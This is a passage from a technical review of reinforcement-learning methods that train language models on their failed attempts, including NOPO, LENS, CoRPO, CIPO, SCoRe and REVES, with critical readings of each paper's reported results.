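The most confident attempt scores $-1/G$, and the others score between $-1/G$ and zero. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score, without dividing by the standard deviation, and multiplies the group's contribution by 0.25.

The subtraction gives the less confident wrong answers positive advantages. The update then at least has a direction, because it moves probability from more confident wrong answers to less confident ones. Feng and colleagues regard this as a form of exploration, but a less confident wrong answer isn't necessarily closer to the right one.

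They trained two models with 16 attempts per problem and tested them on MATH, averaging two runs:

| Model | Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.1 | 67.1 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LENS | 56.6 | 68.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 67.1 | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LENS | 68.6 | 79.3 | 84.4 |

The gains were largest on the hardest problems. LENS also changes the penalties in mixed groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama with different training data. Pass@1 was 56.9% with plain GRPO, 57.4% with only the mixed-group change, 58.1% with only the all-failed-group change, and 58.6% with both.

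Given the published formulas, it is surprising that the all-failed groups had any visible effect. With 16 attempts, the scores in such a group differ by less than 1/16, and the factor of 0.25 reduces this to less than 1/64. By contrast, GRPO's advantages in a mixed group have a standard deviation of 1. Unless the code uses a larger scale than the paper describes, an attempt in an all-failed group has at most a percent or two of the influence of a typical attempt in a mixed group. The separate test ran each variant only once, so part of that 1.2-point gain could be run-to-run variation.

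### When only the rejections are reliable

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives all-failed groups no weight. It deals with checks that can show an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails a unit test has a bug, but a program that passes two tests may still fail others.

They describe such a check by two probabilities: the chance that a rejected answer is truly wrong, and the chance that an accepted answer is wrong anyway. If the first is high and the second is too large to ignore, the check has one-sided verifiability. They measured five cases with Qwen3-4B before training:

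| Problem set | Check | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and allowed values | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same model looks for errors | 46.3% | 12.5% |

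In the first four cases, every rejected answer is wrong, because the checks test conditions that every correct answer must meet. On OlympiadBench, 95.8% of rejected answers were wrong. There, the model was instructed to reject a solution only after finding a specific error that changed the answer. This rule keeps false rejections rare but lets most wrong answers through.

Ordinary GRPO rewards every accepted answer, including the wrong ones. Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) trains only on the rejected ones. It borrows its loss from research on making models forget specific content. For a rejected attempt $y$, let $\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in its log-probability since training began. The loss is

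$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\right)$$

The strength of the penalty is the slope of this loss with respect to $\Delta$, which equals $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ ($\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in DPO). It starts at 1, when $\Delta = 0$, and weakens as the attempt becomes less likely, falling to about 0.09 at $\beta\Delta = -3$. With the paper's $\beta$ of 0.1, that point is $\Delta = -30$, which for an attempt of 1,000 tokens means each token's probability has fallen by only about 3%.

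This limit probably matters less in reinforcement learning than in forgetting algorithms. These penalise the same fixed texts repeatedly, whereas NOPO samples fresh attempts at every step, and a model rarely samples attempts that training has made unlikely. The average of $\Delta$ over a model's own attempts is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, so it is never negative.

The second part of NOPO is a weight for the whole group. If the check accepts $c$ of $G$ attempts, NOPO multiplies the group's penalties by $(c/G)^\gamma$, normally with $\gamma = 1$. Xu and colleagues reason that when some attempts survive the check, the freed probability is more likely to go somewhere useful. They use only the number of accepted attempts and never reward any of them. The penalties on each rejected attempt in a group of 16 are:

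| Accepted attempts | Fixed penalty | GRPO | NOPO, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 |

The last column equals the penalty in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, where a failure's advantage is $0 - c/G$. So NOPO begins as that version of GRPO with the rewards removed.

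Xu and colleagues trained models using only the partial checks and then scored them with full test suites or known answers. These are average pass@16 scores over the five problem sets:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 48.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.7 | 48.8 |
| NOPO | 52.9 | 52.1 |

The training and test problems were the same, although the models never received the full test results. A separate experiment is more convincing because it trained Qwen3-4B on CodeContests and tested it on three other programming sets. The model averaged 29.5% with NOPO, 27.7% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training. On CodeContests, NOPO also reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught few errors, NOPO did about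 as well as GRPO.

GRPO did better with a single attempt, scoring a pass@1 of 37.2% on CodeContests compared with 26.9% for NOPO. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 of 25.3% was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO is therefore useful mainly when a user can make many attempts and has some way to pick out the right one.

With 512 attempts per problem, the NOPO model solved 160 of 239 CodeContests problems and the untrained model solved 122. Xu and colleagues interpret this as an expansion of what the model can solve. But at each step they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, so the untrained model could not produce some of its rarer solutions no matter how many attempts it made. NOPO may only have made the tokens in those solutions likely enough to be sampled.

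### Should all-failed groups count?

LENS and NOPO treat all-failed groups differently, but their results don't contradict each other. Xu and colleagues cite LENS but don't test it, and they compare NOPO with methods that penalise every attempt in an all-failed group at full strength. LENS makes a very small adjustment that shifts probability from some wrong answers to others, and it still rewards right answers in mixed groups. It also assumes that the verifier can be trusted when it accepts an answer. A model could therefore benefit from the LENS adjustment even if penalising every attempt in an all-failed group at full strength would harm it.

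One-sided verifiability is not itself a reason to ignore all-failed groups, because they contain only rejections, which are the reliable labels. The argument for ignoring them is that they don't show which responses should become more likely, and this would be equally true with a perfect verifier.

The ablations support NOPO's group weight without settling this point. After training on TACO, Qwen3-4B had these average pass@16 scores on three unseen programming sets:

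| Penalty | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 38.7 |
| Self-limiting, no group weight | 38.5 |
| Self-limiting, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 39.6 |
| Self-limiting, $\gamma = 1$ | 41.4 |
| Self-limiting, $\gamma = 2$ | 39.6 |

The self-limiting loss did no better than a fixed penalty, so the gain came from the group weight. But removing that weight brings back the all-failed groups and also changes the relative weights of the mixed ones. A run that left out only the all-failed groups would have separated the two effects.

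The theory behind LENS can support either choice. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues consider an ideal model that divides probability among right answers in proportion to the current model's probabilities, rather than evenly. Every wrong answer to a problem then gets the same penalty, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. The penalty is zero when no attempt succeeds, as in NOPO.

Some evidence favours using groups in which every attempt failed. In their study of overtraining, Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that updating only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256. All-failed groups therefore seem able to preserve variety, at least for a while. But penalising them at full strength is risky in long runs. Xu and colleagues report that all the methods dominated by penalties could eventually send entropy out of control, and they used a checkpoint from before this happened.

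### Partial credit and lucky guesses

When rewards include partial credit, a failure can score above its group's average, so GRPO may reinforce it for being less bad than the others. This can't happen when rewards are only 0 and 1. Garg, Zhang and colleagues at Cerebras observed the problem while training Qwen3-8B to judge pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong (*CoRPO*, 2025). The model rated both solutions and received a reward of 1 or 0.5 if it rated the right one higher, −1 if it rated them equally or narrowly preferred the wrong one, and −2 if it strongly preferred the wrong one.

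In one example, the model narrowly preferred the wrong program and scored −1. The group's average score was −1.125, so GRPO gave this wrong judgement an advantage of +0.125. In an early training batch, 18% of all attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO) prevents this by setting a minimum for the baseline:

$$b = \max(R_{\text{min}},\ \text{mean reward of the group})$$

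Here $R_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest score that counts as correct, 0 in this experiment. The wrong judgement in the example then gets an advantage of −1. Once the group's average exceeds $R_{\text{min}}$, CoRPO works like GRPO.

CoRPO's change to the baseline may be less fundamental than it looks. If a problem's groups always average below zero, CoRPO uses a fixed baseline of 0, and the choice of baseline doesn't affect the direction of the average update. The model still learns to favour attempts that score −1 over those that score −2, because −1 is the higher reward. The baseline does change the balance between rewards and penalties in each sample, and heavier penalties tend to preserve variety. LENS also gives some failures a positive advantage, and the same reasoning suggests that this does little harm on average.

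Garg and colleagues emphasise that CoRPO transfers better than GRPO to other kinds of task, but the evidence comes mostly from one of two comparisons. After training on programming, the CoRPO model averaged 61.7% on mathematics and the GRPO model 60.2%. After training on mathematics, they scored 47.2% and 47.0% on programming. In both cases, GRPO was about 1.5 points ahead on the kind of task used for training.

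GRPO can also reward an answer that is right by luck. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87 whether the model reached it by reasoning or guessed. The 15 failures each get −0.26, even if in some of them the model reasoned well and made a mistake only at the end. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce four right answers in a group of 16 on average, so a single right answer is weak evidence of good reasoning.

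They overstate the risk when they argue that ordinary mathematics problems share this weakness because about 56% of the MATH training problems have short numerical or similarly restricted answers. Their own estimates of how often a guess succeeds, such as 4.8% for whole numbers from −10 to 10, imply that a random guesser would solve only about 1.5% of the problems. Picking at random from the ten most common answers would score about 2%, not the 20.6% they state, which is the share of problems whose answer is among those ten.

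Their remedy, SignBalance, gives every right attempt an advantage of $c$ and every wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong attempts and $c$ is a constant. If these are counts within the group, as the paper defines them, the ratio between reward and penalty is the same as in GRPO. SignBalance is then GRPO with less weight on problems the model rarely solves and more on those it usually solves. A correct guess still gets the same advantage as a correct, reasoned answer to the same problem, but groups in which guesses make up a large share of the successes have less influence.

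With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, average scores across eight mathematics tests were 34.2% for GRPO, 36.3% for DAPO and 36.6% for SignBalance. SignBalance's largest gain over GRPO, 6.3 points on SAT questions, seems to be four more correct answers on a 64-question test. On MATH-500, the score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. These results are consistent with SignBalance giving up some learning on hard problems in exchange for less noise from guessing, but the differences are small.

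### Smaller penalties for longer failures

The original GRPO divides each attempt's loss by its length, so it penalises each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, argues that this encourages long wrong answers and short right ones. In the exact policy gradient, the advantage $A$ multiplies the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, so dividing by the length $|y|$ has the same effect as replacing $A$ with $A/|y|$.

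Dr. GRPO removes this division. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, it also removes the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Its objective for one group, where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the usual ratio of new to old token probability, is

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon) A_i\big)$$

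DAPO's equal weighting of tokens also stops a failure from gaining by being longer than the others in its group.

The bias may explain some of the growth in response length that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. As evidence for this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's division by length wrote longer wrong answers than right ones. But hard problems could also produce this difference, so the result doesn't show that the formula caused it.

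*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO because the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. This balance can keep the average length steady, but it doesn't remove the preference for long answers among the wrong ones. The paper finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole attempts instead of single tokens.

Training only on wrong answers has no such balance, and *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that it encourages longer outputs under the original formula. After removing the length bias, the paper again compared training on right answers with training on wrong ones and found the same pattern of differences in performance. So the bias is a good reason to change the formula, but it doesn't seem to explain why rewards and penalties have different effects.

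### Wrong answers that look right

The rules so far adjust the penalties on whatever failures the model produces. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) instead generate failures specifically for training. They argue that a model soon learns to avoid obvious errors and has more to learn from wrong answers with convincing reasoning.

They produce these answers with a separate model, by reversing the usual reward:

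1. They train a reward model to give high scores to right solutions and low scores to wrong ones.
2. They train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write solutions that end in a wrong answer but get a high score from the reward model. A second language model also judges the quality of the reasoning, and solutions in the wrong format get a penalty.
3. They pair each of these solutions with a right one from the model they want to improve, and train that model on the pairs with DPO.

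The generated wrong answers were hard to detect. In one example, the reward model scored a plausible wrong solution at 3.34 and a correct one at 3.21, while an ordinary wrong answer scored −3.13. The plausible wrong answers mostly contained errors of knowledge, such as a misstated theorem, within otherwise coherent reasoning.

Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03% over models already trained with reinforcement learning. The results don't bear this out. The averages in the main table also come from dividing the sum of seven test scores by eight. With that corrected, they are:

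| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Plus ordinary wrong answers | Plus plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Penalising plausible wrong answers worked better than penalising ordinary ones for all three models, but the gain over reinforcement learning alone was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. For the largest Qwen model, the gain came entirely from ARC, a set of school science questions, and the average over the other six tests fell slightly.

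An ablation gives somewhat better evidence that plausibility matters. When Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without reinforcement learning first, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they left the reward model's score out of step 2, the average fell to 32.3%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that nearly right failures did the most to hold back the probability of right answers and developed NTHR to spare their sound tokens. A failure's similarity to a right answer could have both effects. If a right and a wrong solution differ only in one theorem, most of their gradients cancel and the remaining update concerns that theorem, which is what the model needs to learn. But the cancellation is imperfect, and the leftover gradient can lower the probability of the steps they share. Di and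 colleagues didn't report how the probability of right answers changed, so it isn't clear how much of the potential benefit their method lost this way.

### Modelling failures in order to avoid them

When successes are almost absent, adjusting the penalties may not be enough. Lee and colleagues designed BaNEL (Bayesian Negative Evidence Learning) for tasks where a model nearly always fails and checking an answer is expensive, as in drug discovery. BaNEL learns what failures look like and filters out new attempts that resemble them:

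1. Sample some attempts from the original model $p_\theta$ and check them.
2. Train a second model, $p_\phi$, to imitate the failures.
3. Sample many new attempts and rank them by $p_\theta(y)/p_\phi(y)$. A low ratio means that an attempt is more typical of failures than of the original model's output.
4. Check only the attempts with the highest ratios, and repeat, keeping the filters from earlier rounds.

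BaNEL avoids the instability of penalties because it never directly lowers the probability of a failed attempt in the original model. The freed probability goes to answers that are reasonably likely under the original model and don't resemble past failures.

Let $\rho$ be the original success rate, $P$ the fraction of attempts that the filter rejects, and $\rho_R$ the success rate among those. The success rate after filtering is

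$$\frac{\rho - P\rho_R}{1-P}$$

If the filter rejects 90% of attempts and none of them would have succeeded, the success rate among the remaining attempts is ten times the original rate. Even an imperfect filter raises the success rate whenever the attempts it rejects are less likely to succeed than average.

*Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (Lee and Fanti, 2025) describes a test in which a small model had to find addition problems that another small model would get wrong. About 0.04% of its attempts succeeded at first. BaNEL could check at most 7,500 attempts, and the experimenters removed any successes from the training data. The success rate rose 278-fold on average, to roughly 11%. The successful attempts showed that the other model was weak on numbers with leading zeros and on sums that require carrying a digit.

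BaNEL uses extra computation to reduce the number of checks. With only brief training of its model of failures, it did no better than simpler methods that reward novelty, but with longer training it did much better. The extra computation is worthwhile if each check is a laboratory experiment, but much less so in mathematics or programming, where checking an attempt takes very little computation and writing it takes far more.

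The addition task also suits BaNEL unusually well, because two simple patterns separate most successes from failures. Lee and Fanti tested BaNEL on grade-school word problems that a model with 0.5 billion parameters almost never solved, and the success rate rose substantially on most of them. Those problems have short solutions, whereas a competition problem allows many more kinds of mistake, and a few thousand failures may not contain a pattern that points towards the right approach.

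## Teaching the model to revise its own wrong answers

Training can also reuse a failed attempt by putting the question and the model's wrong solution into one prompt. The model tries again, and the verifier marks the new answer like any other attempt. A penalty only makes a wrong answer less likely, whereas a successful revision provides a right answer to reinforce. The method helps if revising is easier than starting from scratch and if practice at revising also improves first attempts, but the evidence for both is mixed.

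### From robot arms to self-correction

Turning failures into new tasks is an older idea. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained robot arms on tasks that gave a reward only for success. As *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains, the algorithm replaces the intended goal of a failed run with a state that the run reached, so the run earns a reward. This works when any outcome could have been the goal. If an arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, the run is still a correct example of reaching that spot. But a wrong answer to an equation is rarely a useful answer to some other equation, so methods for mathematics and programming keep the goal and change the starting point.

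*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its own answers. The researchers first had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 MATH problems, then told it that there might be an error in each solution and asked for a rewrite. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model turned correct answers wrong far more often than it fixed incorrect ones. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful revisions mostly taught the model to change very little. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had a similar result, because a model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

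SCoRe works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second answer's reward, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and negative when it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

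| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Of those points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The programming result is more impressive. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, the model fixed 15.2% of problems on the second try, up from 7.9%.

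The bonus could also lead training to favour wrong first answers. If $\alpha$ is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$ in total, which is more than the 2 for two right answers. This could affect training at least if the algorithm credits the first answer with later rewards. It doesn't appear to have done so, since first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus. However, *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that SCoRe's reward soon fell to zero on small Qwen and Llama models, and suggests that a pass-or-fail reward was too coarse for them.

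### How CIPO combines solving and revising

Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO) adds a second stream of attempts to ordinary GRPO training. In the version that Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, tested, each training step works like this:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems, and the verifier marks them.
2. The software selects 128 attempts, some right and some wrong. It puts each one into a prompt after its original problem, as a candidate solution whose correctness is unknown.
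3. The model writes eight new solutions for each of these prompts.
4. GRPO computes advantages within each group of eight, and a single update uses both streams.

The joint objective, leaving out clipping, is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{solve}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{revise}}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{solve}} = \mathbb{E}\big[A \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{J}_{\text{revise}} = \mathbb{E}\big[A' \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, y_c)\big]$$

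where $y$ is an attempt from the first stream, $y_c$ is a selected attempt, $y'$ is a revision of it, $A$ and $A'$ are the advantages of $y$ and $y'$, and $\lambda$ is 1. The second term changes how likely the model is to write a given revision after seeing $y_c$. It does nothing to the probability of $y_c$ itself, which gets its usual advantage in the first stream. To save time, the software builds the prompts from the previous step's attempts. The revisions are still on-policy data, because the current model writes them.

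If the selected attempts were all wrong, the model could learn to change every answer it sees. CIPO therefore includes some right ones and adjusts their share, $\rho$, according to how well the model preserves them. The share starts at 0.3 and stays between 0.2 and 0.8. After each step,

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho\,\big(1 + 0.8\,(0.8 - R_t) + 0.3\max(0, R_{t-1} - R_t) + 0.05\min(c_t, 3)\big)$$

Here $R_t$ is the average reward for revising correct solutions, and $c_t$ counts how many steps in a row $R_t$ has been below the target of 0.8. For example, if $R_t$ has just fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, the multiplier is $1 + 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 1.27$, which raises a share of 0.30 to 0.38.

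As a further safeguard, a revision that turns a right solution into a wrong one gets an extra penalty of 1, so it scores −1 instead of 0. The penalty also affects $R_t$. If a fraction $a$ of right solutions stay right, the average reward is $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, so the target of 0.8 means preserving 90% of them.

CIPO also selects attempts first from problems of medium difficulty (three to six successes out of eight), and uses other problems only when these run out. With $\rho = 0.3$, a step needs 90 wrong attempts. Each medium problem supplies two to five, so roughly 26 of the 128 problems need to be medium to fill the quota. CIPO will therefore seldom select wrong attempts from groups where every attempt failed. It gets more out of problems that GRPO can already learn from, but does little for those that give GRPO no signal.

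Revision can work on harder problems if the prompt contains extra information. In *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters solved only 0.03% of a set of clock-reading problems unaided, but repaired 56.8% of its failures when the prompt included a reference solution. Unlike CIPO, this approach shows the model a reference solution, so some of the repairs may simply be copies.

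### Does a successful revision locate the error?

Ren and colleagues argue that revision assigns credit implicitly. An attempt that goes wrong in its last line should be much easier to correct than one built on a false premise. The two failures would therefore produce different learning signals, whereas GRPO penalises them equally. They don't report how often the model corrected each kind of failure, so the difference in difficulty is plausible but unmeasured.

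Even if the premise is right, the advantage calculation removes most of this difference. Suppose that six of eight revisions of a near miss succeed, but only one of eight revisions of a hopeless attempt does. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The correct revisions of the near miss therefore get +0.58 each, or 3.46 in total, and the single correct revision of the hopeless attempt gets +2.65. The near miss provides somewhat more signal about how to revise, but the first attempt gets no reward for being nearly right. In the first stream, both failures still get the same penalty if they are attempts at the same problem.

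A successful revision also does not show which step was wrong. The model may have corrected one line, ignored the candidate and solved the problem from scratch, or guessed. CIPO treats these cases alike and rewards every token of the revision equally.

Comparing the revisions in a group could assign credit more precisely within an answer. If all eight revisions copy the same sound opening, the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel, as in any GRPO group, so training mostly affects the part where the revisions differ. This depends on the model keeping the sound part of the old attempt, and Ren and colleagues don't measure how often it does.

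Their results on CriticBench, a test of judging and correcting solutions, provide a little indirect evidence about whether CIPO teaches the model where errors lie. CIPO raised the share of mathematics solutions corrected from 67.6% to 75.4%, compared with 70.7% for GRPO. But the score for judging whether a mathematics solution was right was almost the same, at 94.0% with CIPO and 93.9% with GRPO. This score doesn't measure whether the model can find the wrong step, and it had little room to improve. Still, if CIPO had taught the model much about where errors lie, the difference would probably be somewhat larger.

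Seeing a failed attempt may make a model's next attempt less likely to succeed. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B to fix bugs in existing software. After each failed fix, or patch, the agent got a second try, and the paper compared several kinds of prompt for it. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO repaired 15.7% of its failures when the prompt contained the failed patch and the test results, and 18.6% when it started again from scratch. An agent trained on such retries repaired 19.0% with both the patch and the test results, 17.0% from scratch, and 15.7% with the patch alone.

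So the benefit came from the test results. CIPO's prompts are closer to the patch-only case, because they contain an old solution but no feedback. Mathematics may differ, because a written solution, unlike a patch, contains reasoning that the model can check.

### CIPO's results

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. CIPO samples twice as many attempts per training step as plain GRPO, so they also ran two larger versions of GRPO, one with twice as many problems and one with twice as many attempts per problem. The PRIME method estimates how much each step within an attempt contributed.

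| Method | Attempts per step | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests | Pass@32, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.5 | 21.0 | 46.8 | 70.3 |
| PRIME | – | 48.7 | 40.4 | 62.9 | – |
| GRPO | 1,024 | 42.1 | 35.7 | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| GRPO, 256 problems | 2,048 | 40.4 | 33.4 | 59.7 | 79.4 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts each | 2,048 | 44.4 | 37.4 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| CIPO | 2,048 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 85.6 |

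CIPO has the best average, and its lead over GRPO is largest on AIME 2025. PRIME does slightly better than CIPO on AIME 2024 and Minerva. Ren and colleagues emphasise CIPO's lead of 4.7 points over GRPO with a doubled batch. The GRPO run with 16 attempts per problem used just as many attempts and did better, so CIPO's lead of 3.3 points over that run is the fairer figure. The gain was smaller in programming, where they trained Seed-Coder-8B. CIPO averaged 54.3% on two tests, compared with 52.8% for GRPO.

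The CIPO paper takes the pass@32 scores as evidence that CIPO expands what the model can solve. The three tests behind those scores total only 100 problems, and CIPO solved six more than the best GRPO run. Of the two GRPO runs with 128 problems, the one that used fewer attempts solved four more problems on AIME 2024 alone. CIPO probably preserves variety better than GRPO, but an advantage at 32 attempts doesn't settle whether the model gained new abilities.

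Training on revision should help most with debugging, which is a similar task. On DebugBench, a set of faulty programs to repair, Seed-Coder-8B improved from 60.8% to 65.0%. The score was 62.5% for GRPO and 65.6% for Anthropic's much larger 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 7.6 points, but its table shows 4.2.) Learning to revise in mathematics also made Qwen3-4B better at correcting symbolic and algorithmic reasoning, but not answers to common-sense questions.

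### The safeguards matter more than the revisions

CIPO's ablations are less favourable than its main results. Each of these runs removed one part of the method:

| Variant | Average of six tests |
|---|---|
| Full CIPO | 64.4 |
| No preference for medium difficulty | 61.0 |
| Old attempts from the untrained model only | 60.5 |
| Fixed mix, half right and half wrong | 60.2 |
| No extra penalty for spoiling right answers | 57.4 |

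None of the reduced versions beats GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, which scored 61.1. A revision stream with only three of its four safeguards seems to help no more than extra ordinary attempts, and without the penalty it does worse than plain GRPO. The safeguards may depend on one another, but they evidently account for at least as much of the improvement as the basic idea does.

The drop to 57.4 is hard to explain from the published algorithm. All eight revisions in a group start from the same old attempt. If that attempt was right, the penalty lowers the score of every wrong revision from 0 to −1, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change, as it should cancel the heavier penalties in *Beyond Variance*.

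The penalty can still affect training by changing the mix of solutions that CIPO replays. Without it, $R_t$ equals $a$ instead of $2a - 1$, so the model reaches the target once it preserves 80% of right solutions, and CIPO then replays fewer of them. A seven-point drop from this indirect effect would be surprising. Perhaps the code computes the advantages differently from the paper. Otherwise, much of the drop may be chance variation between training runs, in which case CIPO's lead of 3.3 points is uncertain too. Repeating the full method and the best GRPO run with several seeds would help settle this.

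The result for old attempts has a more convincing explanation. A model that has improved no longer makes the mistakes it made before training, so practice at correcting them helps less. Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in supervised training, where the model got better at correcting a fixed set of errors but worse at correcting its own.

### Training for many rounds of revision

CIPO trains one round of revision and tests mostly first attempts. REVES, from Northwestern University and Amazon, aims at a different use, in which the model keeps revising until an answer passes a check or the budget runs out. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *REVES*, write the chance of succeeding within $K$ answers as

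$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{all earlier answers were wrong}\}\; V(z_t)\big]$$

where $z_t$ is the prompt for answer $t$, containing the problem, the previous answer and any feedback, and $V(z_t)$ is the chance that the next answer is right. If that chance is always 20%, three answers succeed with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.64 \times 0.2 = 0.49$.

The formula suggests training on each prompt separately. In every pass through the data, REVES lets the model revise its answers for several rounds and keeps the chains of answers that begin wrong and end right. Each wrong answer in these chains becomes two prompts, one to revise the answer and one to judge whether it is correct. REVES then runs ordinary single-answer reinforcement learning on these prompts and the original problems together.

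This avoids a weakness of training on whole chains. If a chain has two wrong answers followed by a right one, that method gives all three the same positive credit, and the credit for the wrong ones cancels only on average over many chains. REVES never rewards the wrong answers. But like CIPO, it therefore gives no credit to a wrong answer that is easy to repair, even though such an answer makes later success more likely. Training on whole chains can pick up this effect on average.

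These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved after different kinds of training:

| Training | LiveCodeBench, first answer | LiveCodeBench, up to 32 | AIME 2024, first answer | AIME 2024, up to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 18.0 | 23.0 | 17.9 | 33.5 |
| Whole chains | 19.4 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 30.3 |
| REVES | 18.9 | 29.5 | 14.9 | 45.7 |

REVES clearly improves repeated revision, but the AIME figures overstate the gain because revision stopped as soon as the answer matched the known one. Under that rule, a model that often changes its answer gets more chances to match than one that keeps repeating its first answer, as with pass@k. When the model trained with REVES used its own confidence to choose among four answers, it scored 19.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 18.7% after training on single answers.

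In programming, the model stopped when its program passed the public test cases, which is a realistic rule. But revision should also be compared with simply trying again. For the model trained on single answers, independent attempts solved 27.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems and revision solved 23.0%. After REVES training, independent attempts solved 29.3% and revision solved 29.5%, so revision became about as good as trying again on this test, but hardly better.

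### Learning from a stronger model's failures

*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using 69,000 solutions from a better model, DeepSeek-R1, that a checking program had marked wrong. The model attempts each problem eight times. For the first 50 steps, four of the prompts include one of these wrong solutions, with a warning that it may contain mistakes, and the other four give only the problem. The share of prompts with a wrong solution then shrinks to zero by about step 250, so the model finishes training under the same conditions as in the tests.

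All eight attempts share one baseline, so a problem the model can't solve unaided may still produce a mixed group if an assisted attempt succeeds. Training then rewards the solution written with the hint and penalizes the unaided failures.

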